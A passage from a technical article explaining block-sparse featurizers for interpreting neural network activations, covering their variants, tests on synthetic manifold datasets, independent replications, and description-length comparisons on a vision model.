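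The formula for λ should not be taken literally, because its value depends on the units. It compares the probability that a block is off with a probability per unit of volume. Fel and colleagues remark that λ grows with the block dimension, because V scales as Rᵇ, so a feature gets more dimensions only if they improve the reconstruction enough. That holds for large balls, but the volume of a ball of radius 1 peaks at five dimensions and then shrinks. In practice, experimenters choose the number of active blocks or tune the penalty instead of calculating λ from the formula.

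The derivation also treats the directions as known, but a featurizer has to learn them. Even with known directions, finding the best code is hard when the blocks overlap, because the value of switching on one block depends on which others are on. There are about 175 million ways to choose four blocks out of 256, so practical featurizers need an approximation.

### Why only the norm of a block counts

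The coordinates in zᵢ depend on which perpendicular axes we use to describe the subspace. For example, if a block has coordinates (0.6, 0.8) and we rotate its two axes by 53 degrees, the same point has coordinates (1, 0). A penalty on the sum of the coordinates would fall from 1.4 to 1, and a penalty on the number of nonzero coordinates would fall from 2 to 1. Both penalties would favour the second set of axes, although the block's contribution to the activation is identical.

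The norm ‖zᵢ‖, the distance of the point from the origin, is 1 in both descriptions. A fair penalty, one that rotations leave unchanged, can depend only on this norm, because a rotation can move any point in the block to any other point at the same distance from the origin. Two such penalties are the number of active blocks, meaning those with a norm above zero, and the sum of the blocks' norms.

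### Three variants

Fel and colleagues built three featurizers on this principle. All of them reconstruct the activation as x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …, but they differ in how the encoder produces the code and in the constraints on the directions.

| Variant | Preliminary code | Which blocks stay on | Constraint or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | xW + a, with W and a learned separately from the decoder | The k with the largest norms | Limit on the size of each Dᵢ |
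| Grassmannian | γxDᵢᵀ for each block, with one learned number γ | The k with the largest norms | Directions in a block are perpendicular and have length 1 |
| Group Lasso | xW + a, as in Vanilla | Those whose norm exceeds a learned threshold | Penalty λ(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + …) |

The Vanilla BSF is the closest to a top-k SAE. It keeps k blocks instead of k atoms, and its loss is the reconstruction error. If the encoder doubles a block's code while the decoder halves its directions, the reconstruction stays the same but the block ranks higher. The limit on Dᵢ (the squares of its entries may add up to at most 1) is meant to prevent this, but it is only an upper limit, so a block can still gain an advantage by making its decoder smaller. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Vanilla BSFs to models that control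 robots, removes this advantage by multiplying each block's norm by the size of its decoder before ranking. It also ranks blocks across a batch of activations during training, so some activations can use more blocks than others.

The Grassmannian BSF is named after the Grassmannian, the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. Its encoder uses the decoder's directions, so each block measures how much of the activation lies in its subspace. Training pulls the directions within a block away from right angles, so QR decomposition restores the right angles every 20 steps. The number γ rescales the whole code to make up for the energy lost by tying the encoder to the decoder. This variant has about half as many weights to learn as the Vanilla BSF, and the norm of a block's code is exactly the length of its contribution. In the Vanilla BSF, the directions in a block may not be at right angles,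 so the two lengths can differ. But its encoder has separate weights and can learn to ignore some of the interference from overlapping blocks, which a tied encoder can't do.

The Group Lasso BSF lets the number of active blocks vary. It applies a block soft-threshold, which multiplies each block zᵢ by 1 − θᵢ/‖zᵢ‖, or by zero if that number is negative, where θᵢ is a learned threshold for that block. Training penalises the sum of the block norms, a smoother substitute for counting active blocks that is easier to optimise. Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only while the number of active blocks is above a target, because this controls the number better than adjusting the penalty's weight λ alone. They describe this as a practical device rather than a principled solution.

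All three variants can have dead blocks, which never fire and therefore never improve. An auxiliary loss addresses this by training the k blocks just below the cut-off to reconstruct what the selected blocks missed.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun say that block sparsity itself matters more than the choice of variant.

### An example with three blocks

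Suppose a six-dimensional activation space is divided into three perpendicular two-dimensional blocks. For one activation, the preliminary code is (0.6, 0.8) in the first block, (0.1, 0) in the second and (0, 2) in the third. The blocks' norms are 1, 0.1 and 2. The table compares selection and soft-thresholding by block with the same operations by coordinate.

| Rule | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
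|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary code | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Keep the two largest blocks | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Keep the two largest coordinates | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Block soft-threshold at 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0, 1.5) |
| Coordinate soft-threshold at 0.5 | (0.1, 0.3) | (0, 0) | (0, 1.5) |

Keeping the two largest blocks leaves the first and third unchanged and removes the second, which gives a squared error of 0.01. The threshold of 0.31 calculated earlier would keep the same two blocks.

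The first block might represent the weekday circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at 51. Its code is at 53 degrees, close to Tuesday. The block soft-threshold halves both coordinates, which shortens the code but keeps its angle at 53 degrees. Subtracting 0.5 from each coordinate instead moves the angle to about 72 degrees, two-fifths of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday. Keeping only the two largest coordinates moves it to 90 degrees, closer to Wednesday than to Tuesday. Rules that treat coordinates separately can therefore change which value of a concept the code represents, while block rules change only how strongly the concept appears.

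Comparing two blocks with two coordinates is not quite fair, though, because two blocks contain four coordinates, and keeping the four largest coordinates would reconstruct this activation perfectly. With a fixed set of perpendicular directions and the same number of active coordinates, selecting blocks can never give a lower error than selecting coordinates individually, which allows the same choice or a better one. The advantage of blocks therefore has to come from making the activation easier to interpret. Researchers comparing BSFs with SAEs need to state whether they match the number of active features or the number of active coordinates.

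### Why there is no ReLU

Block-sparse featurizers allow negative coefficients and apply no ReLU or other operation to individual coordinates. A ReLU would set every negative coordinate to zero, confining a two-dimensional block to a quarter of its plane. On the weekday circle, only Monday and Tuesday lie in that quarter, so the other five days would lose one or both coordinates. Rotating the axes would change which days kept both coordinates, so the choice of axes would matter again. Block-sparse featurizers are still nonlinear without a ReLU, because selecting or shrinking blocks is nonlinear. Fel, Kowal and Byun say that leaving out the ReLU mattered for every variant.

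When the block size b is 1, the norm of a block is the absolute value of its one coefficient, and the Vanilla BSF becomes a top-k SAE with signed coefficients. One atom can represent both a direction and its opposite, whereas an SAE with a ReLU needs two. Fel and colleagues use this signed SAE as their main baseline, and the robot study uses it for all its SAEs. Comparing a BSF with this baseline isolates the effect of block size well, but it is not the kind of SAE that most language-model researchers have trained.

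### Reading a trained block

An SAE atom has a single activation value, while a block has a norm and a position. Fel and colleagues interpret the norm ‖zᵢ‖ as the strength of the concept. For an image model, they calculate the norm for each patch and overlay the values on the image as a heatmap, as researchers do with SAE atoms.

To find where on the manifold an input lies, Fel, Kowal and Byun apply PCA to the block's contributions zᵢDᵢ from many inputs. The first few principal components become the coordinates of a plot, and the first three also set the red, green and blue values of each patch's colour. Patches with similar colours are close together in the block. In one block that fires on arches, for example, the colour changes smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top.

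PCA is necessary because the block's own axes are arbitrary. If we rotate a block's directions and apply the matching rotation to its encoder, the code rotates too, but the norm, the contribution and the reconstruction stay the same. The loss is therefore the same for every such rotation of the axes. Labelling a block's first coordinate as if it were an SAE atom would mean naming a direction that might not be an axis in another, equally good solution. PCA replaces these axes with ones that depend on the data.

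Even principal components are not always unique. If points are evenly spaced on a circle, every direction in the plane has the same variance, so PCA can return any pair of perpendicular axes. The angles between the days would still be meaningful, but the choice of zero angle would be arbitrary. PCA also gives coordinates in the flat subspace rather than along the curve. To turn a position in a helix-shaped block into a single number, a researcher has to fit a curve to the points.

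Interpreting the norm as strength works best for shapes like the weekday circle, where every value is equally far from the origin. It works less well for a filled disk, where a point near the centre has a small norm even when the concept is fully present. The encoder may therefore leave the block off. An input with a weak version of the concept could produce the same small norm, and nothing in the code would distinguish the two cases.

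A block-sparse featurizer finds flat subspaces, and its learning rule contains no information about curves. The prior spreads probability evenly over the whole ball, and the encoder and decoder can use every point of the subspace. Someone has to plot the points inside a subspace to see whether they form a circle, a surface or a shapeless cloud.

### Older forms of the idea

Block sparsity was used in statistics before it was used in interpretability. Yuan and Lin introduced the group lasso in 2006 for regression with variables that come in groups. For instance, if a model describes a person's region with several yes-or-no variables, it makes sense to keep all of them or none. The ordinary lasso, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, can keep some and drop others. The group lasso instead penalises the sum of the groups' norms, as does the third BSF.

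Engineers developed the same idea for reconstructing signals from limited measurements. *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (2009) gives two reasons for studying blocks. First, the nonzero entries of real signals often come in clusters. Second, many problems in which a signal lies in one of several possible subspaces can be rewritten as a search for a few active blocks. One example is a signal that occupies several separate frequency bands. Fel and colleagues assume a sum of flat subspaces, which has the same form.

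This literature also shows when the right blocks can be found. Its central quantity is block-coherence, which *Block-Sparsity* (2008), by Eldar and Bölcskei, uses to measure how much blocks overlap. Dalili and Mahdavi cite a version of the resulting guarantee for blocks with perpendicular directions. Let μ be the largest cosine between a direction in one block's subspace and a direction in another's. A method that adds one block at a time is certain to find all s active blocks, provided there is no noise and

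s < ½(1 + 1/μ)

If μ is 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five active blocks. Actual featurizers are far from meeting its condition. Dalili and Mahdavi's featurizer for GPT-2 uses 20 active blocks out of 4,096 in a space of 768 dimensions, which would require μ to be below 0.026, but the cosine between two random directions in that space is typically about 0.036. A featurizer may still find the right blocks without meeting the condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. But the guarantee also assumes known blocks and a step-by-step search, whereas a BSF has to learn its blocks and choose among them in a single pass.

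The most similar method in vision science is independent subspace analysis, which uses small groups of filters to model cells that respond to an edge regardless of its phase. If two filters respond to an edge of phase φ with strengths cos φ and sin φ, the squared strengths always sum to 1, and this sum is the squared norm of a two-dimensional block. Models of the visual cortex keep only the norm because they are meant to explain why the cell's response doesn't change with phase. Fel and colleagues also keep the phase because it gives the position on the manifold.

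In 2021, Theodosis and colleagues studied how autoencoders with grouped codes converge. Fel and colleagues say their contribution is to connect this older work to the evidence for manifolds in neural networks, and to use it to design featurizers for the networks' activations.

### Assumptions that may fail

The derivation depends on the accuracy of its description of activations, including the claim that each manifold fits in a few flat dimensions. The theory based on word counts predicts that the manifolds for concepts such as the months or historical years do not fit. For a cyclic concept with many evenly spaced values, its formula implies that a block of four dimensions can capture at most 76 percent of the variance and a block of 16 at most 93 percent. The remaining variance has to go into other blocks or into the error.

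Fel and colleagues expect training to keep the spans small, because large ones overlap and interfere. To avoid overlap among the manifolds active at one time, their number times b must not exceed the number of neurons. With 64 active manifolds in a layer of 768 neurons, each span can have up to 12 dimensions. This argument makes very large spans unlikely, but it doesn't explain why two to four dimensions should be enough.

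The featurizers also give every block the same size, although concepts differ in dimension. The block size is only an upper limit, so a one-dimensional feature fits in a three-dimensional block, but other features can occupy the unused dimensions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026), an independent study from Columbia University, found up to three one-dimensional features in a single block. Top-k selection does not favor separating them. If the features appear in different activations, the shared block fires no more often than separate blocks would in total. If they appear together, sharing leaves room for another block among the k selected.

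Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to solve this with a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks. Ranking blocks by norm usually selected the three-dimensional ones, because vectors with more coordinates tend to have larger norms. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size selected the one-dimensional blocks too often. Subtracting a penalty for each dimension also failed, although the derivation suggests something similar, and so did replacing top-k selection with a threshold. They calculated that the right assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size. Training could not reach that assignment, because a feature learned by one block early in training can move to another only by passing through solutions with a higher loss.

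Dalili and Mahdavi keep the blocks the same size but penalize unneeded dimensions. Their featurizer, SASA, selects blocks by norm in nearly the same way as the Vanilla BSF. It adds a penalty on the nuclear norm (the total amount of stretching along the principal directions) of each block's combined encoder and decoder. The penalty pushes weakly used directions towards zero. On artificial data, it reduced the effective dimension of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above 1, while blocks matched to eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9.

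The penalty can also keep a feature from being split between blocks. If two blocks span the same subspace, they can divide a feature's points between them without any reconstruction error, and none of the three BSF losses rules this out. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that with their penalty, within a certain range of strengths, every best solution sends almost all the points to one block, which spans exactly the feature's subspace. The proof covers a single feature whose points fill a sphere evenly, with one block active at a time, but not several features at once. Jerpelea and Ananthram found features split between blocks when they trained Grassmannian BSFs on sums of known manifolds.

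The prior also assumes that blocks turn on independently and with equal probability. In real data, eyes usually appear with faces, and some concepts are thousands of times more common than others. If two features almost always occur together, one block with enough dimensions can represent both while counting as only one active block. A person interpreting that block would mistake the two features for a single, more varied concept. Moderate correlations may do little harm, since making some concepts occur together in artificial data hardly changed how well Jerpelea and Ananthram's BSFs recovered them.

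Top-k selection also uses the same number of blocks for a picture of an empty wall as for one of a crowded street, which is part of the problem Hindupur and colleagues identified in ordinary SAEs. The Group Lasso BSF and ranking blocks across a batch both let the number vary between images.

Finally, concepts may not combine by addition. In the model, a concept contributes the same point regardless of which other concepts are present, so context cannot bend or rotate its manifold. Fel and colleagues suspect that applying block sparsity directly to language or video would be the same kind of mismatch as applying an SAE to manifolds. They suggest that hierarchical concepts, or concepts that unfold over time, will need units other than blocks. Their experiments are all on vision and image-generation models.

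## Tests on synthetic data with known manifolds

Nobody has a list of the features inside a real network, so researchers who train a featurizer on real activations can't check whether it found the right ones, even if it reconstructs the activations accurately. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had the right number of atoms and the right number active at a time. Three common kinds explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. A TopK SAE did recover nearly all of them in one setting.

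With synthetic data, researchers choose the true features and can compare them with what a featurizer learns. The comparison is simple when every feature is a single direction. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, pairs atoms with true directions and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. A circle or a sphere has no single direction to compare, so tests with manifolds need a different score.

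### Building a zoo of manifolds

Fel and colleagues adapted the collection of shapes that Bhalla and colleagues used to test SAEs. Their version has 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half are straight segments, consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, and the other half are curved or flat shapes of seven kinds.

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Span dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | 1 | 1 |
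| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Disk | 2 | 2 |
| Helix | 1 | 3 |
| Sphere, torus, Möbius strip, Swiss roll (a sheet rolled into a spiral) | 2 | 3 |

Each feature gets its own random set of perpendicular directions, as many as its span dimension. To make an activation, the program picks four features at random, picks a random point on each and adds the results:

x = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + p₃V₃ + p₄V₄

Here pᵢ holds the coordinates of the point, and the rows of Vᵢ are the feature's directions. Fel and colleagues generated 300,000 noiseless activations for training and 100,000 for testing, and recorded the four points used to make each test activation.

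The span dimensions of all 128 features add up to about 237, so their subspaces have to overlap, as in superposition. A single activation uses only seven or eight dimensions on average.

The shapes also need similar sizes. The Swiss roll's raw coordinates reach about 14, while the circle's reach only 1. Without rescaling, the Swiss rolls would dominate the reconstruction loss, and a featurizer could treat the small shapes as noise. Fel and colleagues therefore centre each shape on the origin and rescale it so that the mean squared distance of its points from the origin is 1.

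### Scoring one block at a time

For each feature, the test finds the block whose firing best predicts when the feature is present and reconstructs the feature's contribution from that block alone. The block's score is the R² of this reconstruction over the test activations that contain the feature. The final score is the average over features.

This score penalises a featurizer for splitting a manifold across blocks, even if the blocks together reconstruct it perfectly. If one block captures the horizontal axis of the weekday circle and another captures the vertical axis, they reconstruct every day together, but each scores only 0.5. If two blocks divide a sphere's three axes between them, the better one scores 0.67. A block also scores lower when it captures parts of other features.

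An SAE has no blocks, so Fel and colleagues evaluate it using the best-fitting atoms for each feature, two for a circle and three for a sphere. They also calculate a ceiling with an oracle that is given the subspaces of the four active features and fits their contributions by least squares.

### Block-sparse featurizers against other designs

The comparison included two recent featurizers with multidimensional units, SMixAE and MFA, both in their published form and with repairs.

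| Featurizer | Mean R² | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | |
| Three BSF variants | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The BSFs came close to the oracle with a single encoder pass and no information about which features were active. Half of the features are segments, which a single atom can represent, so the SAE's average overstates how well it recovers the other shapes. If it recovered the segments as well as the BSFs did, its average on the other shapes would be only about 0.1.

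Each score comes from the best configuration in a sweep over the number of blocks, their size and how many are active. The best Vanilla BSF had 256 blocks of four directions each, with four blocks active. This gave it two blocks per feature, enough directions in each block to cover the largest feature span, and as many active blocks as active features. Someone working with a real network would not know the number of features, their spans or how many are active.

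### Repairing SMixAE

SMixAE consists of many small autoencoders, called experts, each with a code of a few dimensions. It passes the activation through a LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, then ranks the experts by the norms of their codes across a whole batch. Fel and colleagues removed the LeakyReLU and selected a fixed number of experts for each activation, as the Vanilla BSF does. This raised the score from 0.71 to 0.85.

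The paper describes the result as support for block sparsity, but the experiment changed two things at once. Selecting a fixed number of experts also suits this dataset, because every activation contains exactly four features.

### Why a mixture cannot represent a sum

MFA, short for mixture of factor analysers, fails for a more basic reason. It assumes that each activation comes from one of many regions. To generate an activation, the model picks a region c and a point z within it:

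x = μ_c + zW_c + noise

where μ_c is the region's centre and the rows of W_c are its directions. A region can have several dimensions, but only one region is active at a time.

MFA reconstructs an activation by estimating the probability that it came from each region, then averaging the regions' reconstructions with these probabilities as weights. This can fail when two concepts are present at once, because MFA treats them as alternatives. Suppose "Tuesday" contributes (1, 0) and "cold" contributes (0, 1), so a sentence about a cold Tuesday has the activation (1, 1). The Tuesday region reconstructs (1, 0) and the cold region reconstructs (0, 1). Equal weights give (0.5, 0.5), and other weights only move the result along the line between the two points, which doesn't pass through (1, 1).

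More concepts make the problem worse. If four perpendicular contributions have equal length, the best weights are a quarter each, so each contribution is reconstructed at a quarter of its strength and the R² is 1 − (3/4)², or about 0.44. In the test, MFA's R² on whole activations levelled off at about 0.47. As with landmarks, every combination would need its own region, and there are about 10.7 million ways to choose four features out of 128.

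The repair keeps the subspaces MFA learned but drops the averaging. For each activation, it selects the few subspaces that fit best and solves one least-squares problem for all of them, so their contributions add. The model can then be trained a little further with block selection. Recovery rises to 0.88, which suggests that the subspaces were useful but MFA combined them wrongly. Fel and colleagues call this a heuristic rather than a coherent model, since it abandons the assumption under which MFA learned the subspaces. The score is also not directly comparable with the BSFs' scores, because solving a least-squares problem for each activation is more precise than a single pass through an encoder.

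### An independent test

Jerpelea and Ananthram repeated the test with the same numbers of features, dimensions, active features and training samples, but got a much lower score. They trained only the Grassmannian variant, which uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. It had 256 three-dimensional blocks, with four active at a time. Their SAE had as many parameters and active coordinates as the BSF.

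They also tried two ways of grouping the SAE's atoms after training, based on when the atoms fire. In a second dataset, some features tended to occur together.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, raw atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The BSF scored highest on both datasets, but the size of its lead depends heavily on what it is compared with. On independent features, grouping the SAE's atoms by partial correlation closes about 70 percent of the gap between the raw atoms and the BSF. Much of the SAE's low score therefore comes from its atoms being ungrouped rather than from missing information.

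Correlated features make grouping harder. If two features often occur together, their atoms often fire together, and a method that relies on firing patterns may put them in the same group. Partial correlation is less affected because it controls for the other atoms. A BSF assigns atoms to groups before training and learns the atoms from reconstruction error, which would explain why its score stayed the same.

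### Ten training runs

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs on the same data, changing only the random seed, to see whether blocks vary between training runs as SAE atoms do. Each segment, sphere, helix and torus almost always had a single block that recovered it. Recovery of the other shapes, such as circles, disks and Swiss rolls, varied from run to run.

In a detailed comparison of two of the runs, most blocks in one had a clear match in the other that fired on the same activations. The matches were weaker for features that tend to split across blocks, which fits the claim by Bhalla and colleagues that divided manifolds make featurizers unstable. But all ten runs used block-sparse featurizers, so the results don't show whether blocks are more stable than atoms.

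### One manifold in two blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram then counted how many blocks each feature needed to reach an R² of 0.8. Features needed one block, two blocks, or more than eight, and they counted more than eight as a failure. A single block captured each feature in at least one of the ten runs, so no shape was impossible to learn. Whether a feature splits across blocks seems to depend on chance during training.

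The two blocks usually hold nearly perpendicular parts of the feature. They divide a circle by axis, rather than by arc as tiling atoms do. Someone who looked at only one block might see the weekday circle flattened into a line, with Tuesday and Sunday at the same point. The block would look like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, with no sign in the plot that half of the concept was missing.

Features still split across blocks whether the dictionary had 128, 256 or 512 blocks, even though 128 would be exactly one per feature. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made the splitting worse, and no feature fitted in a single block any more. This is a concern for real networks, where researchers have to guess how many features are active.

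To see how splits develop, Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks in a pair started to specialise in the same feature at about the third epoch (pass through the data). Their subspaces first grew more alike, reaching about twice the overlap of random blocks, and then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular.

Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that both blocks first learn the feature's strongest axes. Each block learns only from the activations on which it fires, which reinforces whatever distinguishes it from the other. Once each covers something the other lacks, removing either would increase the loss. They say they don't fully understand the process. Two perpendicular halves reconstruct a feature best when both fire, but the limit of four active blocks discourages this. The halves fire together only somewhat more often than chance. Removing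 the auxiliary loss for inactive blocks made no significant difference, and neither did changing whether the number of active blocks varied during training.

### Several features in one block

The opposite failure is the merging described in the previous section, where several straight features share one block. Using a mixture of block sizes didn't help. The mixture had 128 one-dimensional blocks, 38 two-dimensional blocks and 90 three-dimensional blocks, exactly two of the right size for every feature in the zoo, so a shortage of suitable blocks can't explain the failure.

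Merging gets worse when a featurizer has to describe two models at once. A crosscoder computes one code from both models' activations and decodes it separately for each model. In a second zoo, 64 features occurred in both models, 32 only in model A and 32 only in model B. The block version of the crosscoder often put a feature of A and an unrelated feature of B in the same block. A block has several coordinates, so the decoder for A can use some and the decoder for B the rest. An atom has only one coefficient, so it can't easily represent two features unless they always have the same strength. Reserving separate blocks for A, for B and for shared features made this merging much rarer.

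### Tournament Top-K

Jerpelea and Ananthram's remedy for splitting is a selection rule called Tournament Top-K. It prevents blocks with overlapping subspaces from being active together, so that one of them has to learn the whole feature. The measure of overlap, Ω, considers only the directions that the blocks actually use. Training starts with about 16 epochs of ordinary top-k selection, which gives the blocks time to specialise. After that, the rule works as follows for each activation:

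1. Rank the blocks by norm and accept the largest.
2. Take the next block. If its overlap with an accepted block is above 0.1, skip it and record a win for the accepted block. Otherwise, accept it.
3. Repeat step 2 until k blocks are active.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins keeps the feature permanently. Whenever the two compete again, the rule accepts the winner and excludes the loser.

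Suppose k is 4 and blocks A to E have norms of 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. Ordinary selection keeps A, B, C and D. If A and B overlap by 0.2, Tournament Top-K skips B, records a win for A, and keeps A, C, D and E. If A and B are halves of one feature, A has to reconstruct that feature without B, and E may supply a feature that ordinary selection left out.

The rule needs two thresholds because early in training, blocks that will split a feature look like blocks that will settle on different features. A threshold of 0.1 identifies a true split only about a third of the time, so the first decisions have to be reversible. If blocks A and B share a feature, A is kept on some activations and B on others, so each learns to reconstruct the whole feature and their overlap rises above 0.5. If they don't share a feature, excluding one has little effect and their overlap falls.

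On the correlated dataset, the share of manifolds recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90, and the mean R² also rose.

It is not yet known how the rule would work on features that really overlap. In the zoo, each feature has random directions, so a large overlap usually means two blocks are splitting one feature. In a real network, related concepts such as "dog" and "animal" might share directions and occur together, and the rule would then suppress one of them. Jerpelea and Ananthram also based the thresholds on pairs of blocks they knew were splitting a feature, and such pairs would be hard to identify without knowing the true features.

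### Why one team got 0.95 and another 0.77

Differences in the data can't explain much of the gap, since both teams used nearly the same zoo. A third test helps narrow down the cause. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, rebuilt the zoo and trained all three variants with Goodfire's published code. They used 256 four-dimensional blocks with about four active, 200 epochs and three random seeds, and chose checkpoints by reconstruction error, which doesn't require knowing the true features.

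| Variant | Fel and colleagues | Chang and Krutsylo | Jerpelea and Ananthram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.97 | |
| Group Lasso | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.95 | |
| Grassmannian | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.77 |

The Vanilla result held up well. The Grassmannian variant did worse than the others, which accounts for about half of the gap between 0.95 and 0.77.

A likely reason is that its tied encoder can't learn to filter out interference from the other three active features, so each block picks up part of them. On average, a random direction in 128 dimensions has 3/128 of its squared length inside a given three-dimensional subspace. The three other features therefore add a squared error of about 9/128, or 0.07, and even a block with exactly the right directions would score only about 0.93. With four-dimensional blocks, the estimate is 0.91.

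By this rough estimate, Chang and Krutsylo's Grassmannian BSFs came close to their ceiling, while Jerpelea and Ananthram's fell 0.16 short of theirs. Splitting and merging probably explain much of the shortfall, but it isn't clear why they would be more common in one study than the other. Perhaps a spare dimension in each block makes training easier. The training settings may also matter, since Fel and colleagues reported the best result of a sweep, whereas Jerpelea and Ananthram reported one from a fixed configuration. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

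Chang and Krutsylo also tested a Vanilla BSF that used labels to assign each feature to a block. It scored 0.98 on average, and every assigned block scored above 0.90 in every run. This result and the ten-seed experiment suggest that the blocks can represent all the features, but that unsupervised training doesn't reliably get them to do so.

### Data that match the featurizer

All of these tests generate activations that satisfy the assumption behind block-sparse featurizers. Each activation is an exact sum of points from four manifolds, and each manifold lies in a flat subspace of at most three dimensions. The manifolds all appear equally often and are equally large. The tests show whether training can find the manifolds when the assumption is true, but not whether it is true of neural networks. Chang and Krutsylo likewise warn that recovering synthetic features doesn't establish that features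 can be recovered from natural images.

The ranking of the featurizers also depends on the data. MFA would suit data in which each activation comes from a single region, and an SAE would suit data in which every feature is a single direction. The failures are more informative than the high scores because features split and merged even under conditions designed to suit the block-sparse featurizer, so there is little reason to expect fewer problems on messier data.

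Jerpelea and Ananthram tested only one departure from these conditions, correlated features. A harder zoo could include rare features, a varying number of active features, or shapes that change when other features are present. It could also include curves with many ripples, like those the word-count theory predicts for months and years. No small block can hold such a curve, so a featurizer with small blocks would have to split it, and the test would need to measure how useful the split is.

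## Block-sparse featurizers on vision models

The synthetic tests don't show whether a trained network's activations resemble the sums of manifolds that block-sparse featurizers assume. Fel and colleagues looked for such manifolds mainly in DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that learns from images without labels. They used its base-sized version, which splits a picture into 196 patches, and trained featurizers on the 768 numbers its final layer produces for each patch. They had no known features to check the results against, so they relied on indirect evidence about how compactly blocks describe the activations and whether single blocks match something measurable in the images.

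### How accurate a reconstruction has to be

No featurizer rebuilds an activation exactly, so Fel and colleagues tested how much error matters. They rounded every number in the activations to a multiple of some step size, then passed the results to linear probes trained on the originals. Performance on image classification and segmentation (labelling each region) hardly dropped until R² fell below about 0.8. Depth estimation was more sensitive to error and needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95 percent of its accuracy.

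They treat these values as the fidelity a featurizer must reach. But rounding spreads its error fairly evenly over all directions, while a featurizer can reconstruct common features well and leave out rare ones, so the same R² may come with a more serious loss. Training probes on the featurizers' codes is a more direct check. These probes outperformed probes on the raw activations at classification and nearly matched them at segmentation and depth. The classification result is weak evidence for blocks, because a linear probe has thousands of coordinates to use in the codes and only 768 in the raw activations.

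### Counting bits

R² can't tell us which block size is best. Across the 288 featurizers in the main sweep, it rose with the number of blocks, the number active at a time and the block size. Fel and colleagues therefore used minimum description length, the principle that a better description of some data lets one transmit the data in fewer bits. For G blocks of size b, with k of them active and an allowed error of δ per direction, the cost of one activation has four parts:

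- The support is the list of active blocks. Sending it takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from G.
- The code consists of the coordinates inside the active blocks. A coordinate with variance σ² costs ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits, so one whose variance is 15 times δ costs 2 bits.
- The residual is the part of the activation that the blocks miss. The same formula gives the cost along each of its 768 principal directions.
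- The dictionary is the set of learned directions. The sender transmits it once, so N activations share its cost, which comes to ½Gb(768 − b) log₂(N)/N bits each.

Fel and colleagues consider the support, meaning which blocks or atoms are active, the most important part. Suppose a BSF has 1,000 blocks of size 4, with 8 active. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose the 8 blocks, so specifying the choice takes about 64 bits. An SAE with the same 4,000 directions and 32 active atoms needs about 265 bits. Both also have 32 coefficients, and if each takes 2 bits, the totals before encoding the residual are 128 and 329 bits. The SAE can choose its atoms more freely and may leave a smaller residual, but its total is lower only if encoding that residual takes over 201 fewer bits.

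With δ set to match an R² of 0.8, the Grassmannian BSF needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four dimensions, and the best size fell as the number of blocks grew. The Vanilla BSF did best with blocks of one to three dimensions. A block of size one is an atom, so in some configurations the SAE did at least as well as larger blocks. The Group Lasso BSF tolerated the largest blocks but left a larger residual. Fel and colleagues caution that the differences near the best size are small, and that the general advantage of blocks is more reliable than any particular number.

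However, the reported advantage comes from a smaller residual, not from the saving in the example. Each curve fixes the number of blocks and the number active and varies only the block size, so encoding the support takes the same number of bits at every point, including the SAE at size one. Larger blocks leave a smaller residual because they have more directions to work with. The dictionary term barely penalizes those extra directions. With 4,096 blocks of size 4 and 250 million patches, about as many as ImageNet's training images contain, it adds only 0.7 bits per activation. A stricter comparison would match the number of directions by setting 4,096 blocks of size 4, with 8 active, against 16,384 atoms, with 32 active. The sweep includes both, but the claim that blocks do better at every width and sparsity is based on the curves, where larger blocks have more directions.

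The formula for bits may also favour larger blocks. The standard formula in information theory assigns no bits to a direction whose variance is at most δ, since omitting it keeps the error within the limit. Fel and colleagues use a smoother version to avoid sudden jumps, and it assigns half a bit when the variance equals δ. The excess can reach 384 bits over the 768 directions of the residual, compared with at most 16 bits for 32 coefficients. The smoothing therefore favours anything that shrinks the residual, and repeating the comparison with the standard formula would show by how much.

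### How many dimensions a block uses

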